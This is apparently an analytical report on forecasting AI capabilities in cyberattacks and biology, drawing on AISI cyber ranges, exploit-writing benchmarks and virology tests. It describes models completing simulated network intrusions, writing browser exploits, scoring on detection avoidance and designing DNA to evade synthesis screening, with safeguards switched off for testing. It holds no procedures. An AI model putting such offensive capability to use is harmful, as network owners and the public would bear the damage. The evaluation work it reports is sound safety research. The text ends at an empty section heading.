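AISI's short hacking tasks each test one or two skills, but an attack on a company's network requires many skills in sequence. To test whether models can carry out a whole attack without human help, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. Testers can count the steps a model completes or how often it finishes the attack. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, the number of steps models completed rose for a year and a half before any model finished the attack, in April 2026.

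### Two scores for The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a company network with four sub-networks and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The model starts with access to the network, the defences are weak, and AISI planted a route for it to find.

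AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on this range. With 10 million tokens per run, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8.

Opus 4.6 got further with more tokens but still didn't finish the attack. When AISI gave it 100 million tokens in each of ten runs, it averaged 16 steps. Under the same conditions, the early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in three of ten runs. The later version finished it in six.

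GPT-5.5 did about as well as the early Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it also averaged around 22 steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI first said it finished two runs out of ten. AISI later gave the figure as three.

From Opus 4.6 to the early Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed rose by a little over a third, while the share of runs finished rose from zero to 30%. The share of runs finished is much noisier than the average number of steps. If the two models had been equally good, all three finished runs would still have been Mythos Preview's about one time in ten.

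Scores on short tasks were a poor guide to which models could finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch gives success rates on AISI's expert-level tasks, the hardest of the short tasks, of 71% for GPT-5.5, 69% for Mythos Preview and 52% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had never finished The Last Ones, even though it could do about half of these tasks.

### Are the steps equally hard?

If they are, and the first failure ends the run, a model that completes each step with probability p has a p³² chance of finishing, as in the earlier example of a 32-step attack. The same assumptions give its average progress:

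average steps completed = p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

We can therefore work out p from a model's average and predict how often it should finish.

| Model and token budget | Average steps | Implied success per step | Predicted finishes | Actual finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million | 1.7 | 63% | about 0% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10 million | 9.8 | 91% | 5% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million | 16 | 95% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
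| Mythos Preview (early version), 100 million | 22 | 98% | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, 100 million | about 22 | 98% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The model matches the general pattern. Finishes stay near zero while the average climbs through the first ten steps or so, then rise quickly. But the model predicts about 11 finishes across the 30 runs in the last three rows, and AISI saw only six. If the model were correct, six or fewer would happen only about 3% of the time.

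The early Mythos Preview's failed runs also got further than they would have if every step were equally hard. Its three finished runs account for 96 of the 220 steps it completed, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, rather than the expected 13 or 14. Seven runs are too few to prove much, but 18 is close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged. Both models seem to have often stopped in the same stretch of the attack, and the newer one sometimes got past it.

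A chain with one hard step can reproduce this. Suppose a model always completes the first 18 steps, gets past the next one 30% of the time, and then always finishes. It averages 22.2 steps and finishes 30% of its runs, almost exactly what AISI measured. The real range must have more than one hard step, since a run by one of the earlier models stopped after 22 steps.

The steps that remained after that best run would also take a human longer on average, by AISI's estimates. Its paper estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack, including about six for the 22 steps the run completed. That is an average of 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the ten that remained. AISI's later reports give 20 hours for the whole attack.

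Models also tend to stall, as GLM-5.2 did after step 11, which wouldn't happen if every step had the same chance of success. McFadyen and colleagues found that two of the five models they examined on this range levelled off before using all their tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off low, apparently because it lacked the skill to go on. The later version of Mythos Preview levelled off high but below the maximum, so its unfinished runs were probably stuck rather than short of tokens.

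Other researchers have found similar results on their own ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that leading AI systems complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks but struggle with long chains of steps once inside a network. Results also varied a lot between runs, so an average of ten attempts may be unreliable.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, but models first completed it later than The Last Ones. The most recent models in AISI's paper averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three. The early Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 failed to finish it, but the later Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs.

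The step counts gave no warning that models would soon complete the whole attack. If the seven steps are equally difficult, an average of 1.3 completed steps implies a 57% chance of success on each step and a 2% chance of completing all seven. To complete all seven 30% of the time, a model needs about 84% success on each step. The best models made that improvement in about two months.

AISI pointed out that the early Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. If a model lacks a skill needed early in an attack chain, testers learn nothing about the skills needed later, and a small improvement in the early skill can reveal all of them at once.

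### What a forecaster could have predicted in February 2026

By February 2026, seven models had come out over 18 months and none had completed The Last Ones. Someone who knew only which runs had finished would have had no trend to fit, because every observed success rate was zero. They also couldn't have confidently ruled out a true success rate as high as 26% for the best model based on its ten failures.

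Waiting for the first success would not have helped either. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic released finished six of ten runs, already past the 50% threshold, so finished runs gave no warning time.

Steps gave more to work with. AISI ran GPT-4o with only 10 million tokens, but its curve had already flattened by then, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes, so we can assume that it would have stayed near 1.7 steps with 100 million. The best average then went from 1.7 to 16 in 18 months. A forecaster could have extended that in at least two ways to predict when a model would average 22 steps:

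| Assumption | Time from February 2026 | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| The average keeps gaining 0.8 steps a month | 8 months | October 2026 |
| The average keeps doubling every 5.6 months | 2.6 months | late April 2026 |

The first forecast was six months late and the second was only weeks late, but February's data weren't enough to show which assumption was better. Constant doubling also can't last long on a test with a maximum of 32.

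A forecaster still had to know what share of runs a model would finish at an average of 22 steps. Waiting for the average to approach 32 would have been far too late, because a model finishes some runs long before its average gets that high. A forecaster using the equal-steps model would have calculated that Opus 4.6 should already be finishing about one run in five, and would have expected the first success at any moment.

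That was nearly right, although the model is wrong about the steps. A more careful forecaster would have noticed that the best run stopped with more than half of the expert's hours still to go. They would have understood the attack better but probably felt less urgency.

The step counts gave a usable warning at least two months before a model could finish The Last Ones. For Cooling Tower, they suggested that completion was far off, but a model finished it soon afterwards.

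### Zero Energy

By July 2026 The Last Ones was no longer very difficult for the best models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, had the best result, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had been building harder ranges, and on 1 December it published the first results from the hardest, Zero Energy.

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. Most importantly, AISI did not deliberately include a route through it, so a model had to find one the designers hadn't intended.

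AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Some press coverage compared the run time with those five months, but they don't measure how long human attackers would need to get through the network.

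The five months affect how much warning the tests gave. About seven months passed between Mythos Preview's release and AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and AISI needed most of that time to make a harder test, Zero Energy. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Models solved it the first time AISI used it, so testers never had a chance to watch scores rise.

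Both Astra models solve the range every time, so the number of finished runs no longer distinguishes them. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as its predecessor and cost well under half as much, so time and cost can still track progress after a range is saturated.

### From none to all

A move from no successes to nothing but successes looks like a break in ability, but a modest improvement can produce it.

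The true success rates may be closer together than the results. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 78%, it would still have a 5% chance of solving it in all 12 runs. If Sol also made 12 attempts and its true rate were 22%, it would have a 5% chance of failing every one. The gap between 22% and 78% is still large, but in a chain of 32 equal steps, a model would close it by raising its success rate on each step from about 95% to 99%.

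There is direct evidence that the models' separate skills were close. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on individual tasks, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

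If an attack required 20 independent tasks like those in the second row, with no retries, Sol would succeed 4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra every time. In a dozen attempts at the whole attack, Sol would probably never succeed. This is only an illustration, because real attacks allow retries and Irregular's tasks aren't the steps of Zero Energy.

Time may also have been a factor. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days to solve the range, so a somewhat slower model could easily run out of time or tokens with the attack half done. Thesis9 notes that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

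Sol's partial progress would help explain the result. If Sol usually got most of the way before failing, a small gain could explain it. If Sol made no progress, the Astra models probably have an ability that it lacks. But AISI's headline results count only solved runs, and partial progress is harder to define here than on The Last Ones because a network without a planted route has no fixed list of steps to count.

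The best reason to suspect a new ability is the way the Astra models worked. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. If Sol can't do this kind of research, that could explain the whole difference. But AISI's earlier ranges all contained a planted route, so models had less need for original research there. That older models didn't do it in those tests is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't.

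Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* finds that Mythos and Sol both scored very far above the earlier trend in the Cyber ECI. Hacking ability did sometimes jump in 2026, but Sol still couldn't solve Zero Energy. The improvement that let models solve it came later and was fairly small on Irregular's separate tasks.

The result is still serious for someone who has to defend a network, because defenders face complete attacks. One OpenAI model never completed an attack, and a successor released within about four months always did.

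### What Zero Energy left untested

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The results therefore measure what the models can do, which is right for a capability threshold. Members of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra don't get the same help with an attack.

A more important limit is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI can't say whether the models would have escaped notice or kept their access on a live network. This could matter a lot, because avoiding detection was the one skill in Irregular's figures where GPT-6 Astra had barely improved on Sol. If a real attack depends on avoiding detection, that may be the hardest step, and the two models might perform similarly on a range with active defenders. Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

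A configuration error made the test easier than AISI had planned by giving the models more access to internal systems. They had no login details, but they effectively started as an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. The Last Ones also starts from inside the network, so neither range tests whether a model can complete an attack from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy.

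The simulated company is smaller than most real ones, and it has no cloud systems or real users. This gives a model fewer ways in, but also less to search. AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so we can't measure the distance between the two thresholds.

AISI has not yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy, so a model from Anthropic or Google might have been able to solve it before GPT-6 Astra did.

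## Writing exploits: from near zero to routine in one model generation

AISI's ranges test many skills together. One of those skills is turning a known software flaw into a working exploit. Anthropic's models went from almost always failing at this to usually succeeding within about two months, between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### Two tests on Firefox

In early 2026 Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser for flaws. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, fixed more than 100 of the bugs the model found, including 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

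Anthropic then tested whether the model could exploit the flaws as well as find them. It ran several hundred attempts from different starting points, which cost about $4,000. The model succeeded twice, where success meant reading and writing a file on the target machine, as an attacker would.

Anthropic turned this experiment into a fixed benchmark for Mythos Preview and describes it in the *System Card* (2026). Testers gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and ran it five times on each, for 250 attempts. An attempt earned full credit if the model ran its own code and copied a secret file, and half credit if it gained only partial control of the program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports working exploits in 181 attempts (72%) and partial control in another 29 (12%).

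We can't say that Mythos Preview was exactly 90 times better, because the two tests were similar but not identical. In the first, the model was asked to exploit each particular flaw, while in the second it could pick the most promising one. We also know the number of attempts in the first test only roughly. Both tests used the same version of Firefox without its sandbox, a barrier that normally contains this kind of attack, so neither shows that a model could take over a real browser.

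Running both models on the second test gives a fairer comparison. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the flaws in that test, and not reliably, so the jump in ability was real.

The freedom to choose a flaw helps explain why the jump was so steep. Mythos Preview used the same two flaws in almost every successful attempt, whichever crash it started from. The benchmark was therefore closer to 250 tries at one or two tasks than to 250 different tasks, so its thresholds had almost no spread. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models, and it exploited four flaws in total across both versions of the benchmark.

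Removing the two flaws also raised the score of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had identified them as the best candidates but couldn't exploit them, and did better once it had to try others. If so, its original score understated its ability to write exploits.

### Why finding flaws came first

A search for flaws can be useful even if it succeeds only once in thousands of tries, and crashes are easy to check automatically. In the Firefox work, Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Every step in an exploit has to work, so the threshold for writing one is close to that of its hardest step. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as writing an exploit for it.

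When Anthropic published these results on 6 March, it said the difference gave defenders the advantage but was unlikely to last very long. The forecast was correct, but it included no date or probability. Mythos Preview came out 32 days later.

People inside Anthropic may have had no warning. The company had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, ten days before it published its forecast. If that version could already write exploits reliably, the capability existed before the forecast was published.

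Someone who read Anthropic's training plans might also have failed to predict the model's ability to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train the model for this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

### Did Anthropic overstate the jump?

Some critics thought so, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and attributed the apparent tie to some scores coming from a weaker early version of Mythos Preview and to several benchmarks being close to saturated. The released version of Mythos Preview was well ahead on newer, harder benchmarks, and Epoch AI used those results to estimate that it was seven months ahead of the hacking trend.

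Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, most of which had early access, the number of serious flaws on record was above the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and more searching finds more flaws even if the model is no better.

Other evidence suggests that earlier models could already find many of the flaws. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages at finding flaws are a lower rate of false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Those advantages save human reviewers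 time, but they are much smaller than the change in exploit writing.

### General ability or one skill?

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which adds many internal benchmarks. Scores on this index rose faster starting with Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated that the new pace was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old one, depending on which earlier model it treated as the end of the old trend.

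When Claude Opus 4.7 came out later in April, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, which makes it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the trend.

Five months is close to Epoch AI's estimate of seven for hacking, and well inside that estimate's confidence interval. The two indices therefore don't show that hacking improved more than general ability did, but both are uncertain. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, and a different selection could change the result. Anthropic attributes the gain to particular advances by its human researchers, so it doesn't know whether the faster pace will continue.

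The change on Firefox seems too large for a moderate general gain to explain. If Opus 4.6 was on the old trend, Mythos Preview was about eight points above it. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, eight points would take a model from 1% to about 5%, but success on Firefox went from 1% or less to 72%.

Much of that difference comes from the narrowness of the Firefox test. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark from several universities, has 898 known flaws in many kinds of software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of them within two hours each and Mythos Preview exploited 157. The success rate rose from 2% to 17%, while the ARC-AGI slope would predict 9%. Exploit writing improved faster than predicted, but it was still far from routine on a varied set of flaws. GPT-5.5 was not far behind Mythos Preview, with 120 flaws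 exploited according to *ExploitGym*.

### Would partial credit have given earlier warning?

A graded test could in principle show progress before the first complete exploit. The table compares the two Claude models at early and late stages of the work. The first two rows come from Carlini and colleagues, who ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale.

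| Test | Result counted | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs | Crashes at the two lowest levels | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source programs | Full control, the highest level | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym | Working exploits for 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench | Full control, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |

Basic crashes roughly doubled, while cases of full control rose from zero to ten. Crash counts alone would have shown a good improvement in finding flaws but given little reason to expect the rise in full control. The middle levels gave hardly any warning, because Opus 4.6 reached the third level only once.

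The last row comes from ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built around V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to Epoch AI, the test gives credit for progress up a ladder of 16 separate abilities, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. Software checks each ability.

Averaging these grades makes the differences between models look smaller than counting the flaws that gave them full control. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives average scores of 9.9 out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.5 for GPT-5.5 in tests where testers sometimes prompted the models to continue. Mythos Preview's average was less than twice GPT-5.5's, but it took full control about ten times as often, for 21 flaws compared with two.

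All the models could trigger the flaws in ExploitBench. According to Cheng and colleagues, only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on the next stage, and only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the protected area after that. ExploitBench appeared only after Mythos Preview. If it had existed in February, about two months before Mythos Preview, it would have shown Opus 4.6 partway through the stages. That would have been a clearer sign than two lucky exploits in several hundred attempts on the Firefox test, but not an earlier one, because that test also used Opus 4.6.

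Giving half credit for partial control on the Firefox test would have added even less warning. Mythos Preview stopped at partial control in only 29 attempts and went on to a full exploit in 181. Measuring a stage gives little warning if models usually get through it as soon as they reach it.

One graded measure did rise well before April. Since 2025 Anthropic has measured how much money models steal in simulation by exploiting smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The total doubled about every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months for later ones, including Mythos Preview. A forecaster could have concluded from the earlier trend that models were getting better at writing exploits in general.

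But the measure is erratic, because the updated test has only 12 contracts and much of Mythos Preview's lead came from being the only model to exploit all of them. There is also no known way to use simulated dollars to predict when models will be able to write browser exploits.

### ExploitBench after four months

ExploitBench was saturated by 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

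The flaws in the benchmark were already public, so a model might have learned about them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test using 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra took full control in 39% of attempts and Sol in 5.5%. Sol's score was low partly because the test limited its number of turns, and the score rose to 11.5% when Sol ran into fewer limits.

Memorisation may explain some of the drop from 100% to 39%, but the two sets of flaws also differ. ExploitBench uses flaws that were known or strongly suspected to allow full control. OpenAI warns that some flaws in its newer set may not allow full control under the test's conditions, so even a perfect model might score well below 100%.

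The newer flaws are better for comparing models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on them more than three times as often as Sol, even when compared with Sol's higher score, so remembering old flaws doesn't explain all of the improvement. Astra also used two zero-days that it discovered during the test.

Scores on ExploitGym, a varied set of tasks, rose quickly over about seven months, but without a single jump like the one on Firefox. Opus 4.6 scored 2% and Mythos Preview scored 17%. OpenAI reports 30% for Sol and 42% for GPT-6 Astra, but these two ran without a time limit, which may account for part of the rise.

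ExploitGym may also leave less room for improvement than a score of 42% suggests. Its makers told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws can lead to full control in the standard setting. If the true figure is 65%, GPT-6 Astra has already exploited about two thirds of the exploitable flaws.

### Can experts tell which tasks are hard?

If experts could rank dangerous tasks by difficulty before any model had solved them, success on easy tasks would show that harder ones were getting closer. Irregular has a benchmark that lets us check this. As Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains, the models attack real devices, databases and networks that keep their usual defences. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and Irregular gives these success rates:

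| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

Sol's success rate did not visibly differ across the first three difficulty ratings. It already solved about one in six Hard challenges when it could solve only 14% of the Easy ones. A government that waited for models to master the Easy group before preparing for Hard attacks would have started too late.

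The results of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, would have been difficult to predict from Sol's. Sol had similar success rates on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, but Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's on the Easy ones and only twice Sol's on the Medium ones. The difficulty ratings did contain some information, since the Easy group rose most, but Sol's scores didn't show it. The thresholds for many Easy challenges were probably just above Sol's level, with those for Medium and Hard challenges more spread out.

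Chance may explain why GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. One split that fits the published totals is 35 Easy, 80 Medium, 102 Hard and 9 Elite challenges. With that split, a nine-point gap between Medium and Hard would appear about one time in five even if the two groups were equally difficult. The scores of zero on Elite challenges would also be weaker evidence than they seem. A model with a 30% chance of solving each Elite challenge would fail all nine about 4% of the time, and one with a 15% chance would do so about 23% of the time.

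Expert ratings have worked better on other tests. On an earlier set of 50 hacking challenges, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 6 of 8 Easy ones, 4 of 28 Medium ones and none of the 12 Hard ones. The difference may be because whoever writes an ordinary challenge knows the solution and can count the steps, while someone rating a real system with no planted flaw doesn't know the solution or whether one exists.

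Another possibility is that people and AI models find different things hard. In an earlier suite, Irregular defined difficulty by human skill, with Easy challenges suitable for people with limited experience and Hard ones difficult even for experienced people. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a method for scoring difficulty that aims to give the same number whether the solver is a human or an AI. If a model can easily read a million lines of code but loses track of a simple plan, no single number will describe a task's difficulty for both people and models.

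### Single tasks and whole scenarios

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* had already found that recent models mostly saturated its single tasks, including those that experts rated as hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks in Irregular's current set at least once.

Models had more room to improve on multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests whether a model can choose between possible routes, keep to its instructions and recover when something goes wrong. Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 59%. In earlier results that Epoch AI collected, Mythos Preview scored 29% and Mythos 5 scored 37%, so scores rose in several steps from April.

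A forecaster with only the short tasks would have predicted too much progress on the scenarios, after predicting too little in the Firefox case. Sol succeeded at finding and exploiting flaws 85% of the time, so it would complete a chain of eight such tasks 27% of the time, which happens to match its actual score on the scenarios. GPT-6 Astra never failed at those tasks, so by the same reasoning it should have completed every scenario, but it failed 41% of the time. The remaining difficulty must come from something those tasks don't measure, such as planning or recovery.

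### Predicting difficulty from a task's description

A statistical model might do better than expert judgement. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tested how well they could predict a task's difficulty from its description, without running any AI agents on it. They checked their predictions against difficulty estimates, which they made by applying item response theory to results for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in fields such as coding, mathematics and hacking.

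Their most useful single kind of clue was how unsure a small language model was about each next word of another model's written reasoning about a task. They also used the length, structure and meaning of the task's description.

They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. Using all the clues, the correlation was 0.40 when the method had learned from other tasks in the same benchmark and 0.23 when the benchmark was new. In a similar analysis, the method picked the harder of two tasks about 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

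Krsteski and Meyer also found that a forecaster can score well on a common measure of accuracy without knowing which tasks are hard. The measure is how often a successful attempt gets a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. Predictions that gave every task the same difficulty still scored 72%, because stronger agents succeed more often whatever the task. Using the fitted difficulties raised the score only to 94%.

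The method uses roughly a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to run agents ten times on each task. It could help a test designer who already has results for some tasks and wants to choose more of similar difficulty. Forecasting a new dangerous ability is more like working with an unfamiliar benchmark, where the method did worst. The method also ranks tasks only against others in the same benchmark, so even a perfect ranking wouldn't show how many points, or months, separate the hardest task from today's best model.

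## Biology: expert-level answers and the harder step to laboratory work

A biology experiment, unlike a cyberattack, needs a person to carry it out, however well a model explains it. Models began to beat experts on written biology tests in 2024. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave novices access to a laboratory and the best models of the time, and found no significant increase in the number who finished the work.

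### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT) in 2025. SecureBio describes it as 322 questions on practical laboratory virology, focused on working out why experiments fail. It covers methods that someone could misuse but leaves out openly hazardous material.

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the virologists on the questions in their specialities.

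o3 wasn't the first model to pass the experts' average. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which lists scores by release date, puts o1 at 35%, and o1 came out in December 2024. Nobody could have used the VCT to see models approaching expert level, because they were already past it when the test appeared.

| Model | Released | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
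| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (limited release) | about 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

The 2026 scores come from SecureBio and Anthropic, which test models differently, so gaps of a few points mean little. But the overall rise is clearly gradual. From o1 to Mythos Preview, the odds of a correct answer rose about 2.5-fold in 16 months. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about four years. The same rise takes less than a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML at the current pace. The VCT's questions therefore seem to vary widely in difficulty, though mistakes in the answer key could also hold down the best models' scores.

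A model can also beat most experts long before it is reliable. In 2025, o3 outperformed nearly all the virologists while getting more than half of the questions wrong. Models scored above 50% about a year or more after they passed the experts' average.

### Other written tests

AISI found that models first outscored experts on open-ended biology questions in early 2024 and on troubleshooting questions in mid-2024. When the troubleshooting questions included images, such as a photograph of a dish of cells, models stayed far behind experts until mid-2025. By late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on the text questions. The experts scored 44% in biology, so the best models were already above 80% and had little room left to improve.

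Results elsewhere are less one-sided. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, another troubleshooting test, where experts score 54%.

In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol scored higher than any human expert on the VCT and on SecureBio's three other knowledge tests. Models still get many questions wrong, so the tests are not saturated. On World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a few specialists have, Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5.

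Anthropic's tests are closer to saturation. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1 on two long virology planning tasks. Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82 on the first task in April. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on that task in June, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded.

The VCT also no longer separates Anthropic's best models. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order.

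In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA that would get past the checks run by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, so there is still plenty of room for higher scores. But Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work.

### Experts' forecasts

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong track records. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Most participants expected this after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. o3 did it by April 2025, so those forecasts were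 too late by about five years or more.

Participants answered only months before o3 met the milestone, so they mostly misjudged how good models already were, rather than how fast models would improve. Running the existing models on the test would have given better warning than asking experts to predict the result.

The experts also estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team. In principle, estimating the risk if AI reaches a milestone is a useful way to prepare, since a forecaster who is wrong about when a capability will arrive can still be right about how dangerous it will be.

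But later forecasters didn't react that strongly. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about a similar outbreak after o3 had met the milestone, and the median estimate was still 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The people and the exact question differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, forecasters seem to have found a fivefold increase in risk less plausible once a model had passed the test and nothing visible had changed.

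### Novices working on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more direct question of how much AI helps a person. The study gave novices written and computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

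On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Each question requires picking out all the correct statements from a list of 4 to 10, so novices without AI did little better than guessing. With AI, people who had barely any relevant knowledge scored slightly above the average virologist.

The samples were small. Ten people without a science background took the written tests, switching between working with and without AI, and 47 people with a technical background did the longer computer tasks. Even so, the confidence interval is far enough from 1 that chance is an unlikely explanation.

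Models working alone often did better than novices using them. o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT, well above the novices' 27.7%, though o3 and the novices may not have answered the same questions. Users evidently get less out of a model when they don't know what to ask or which answer to trust.

AISI found a similar benefit when non-experts wrote plans for a virology experiment. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of people succeeded using only the internet, 54% would succeed with AI.

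### Novices working in a laboratory

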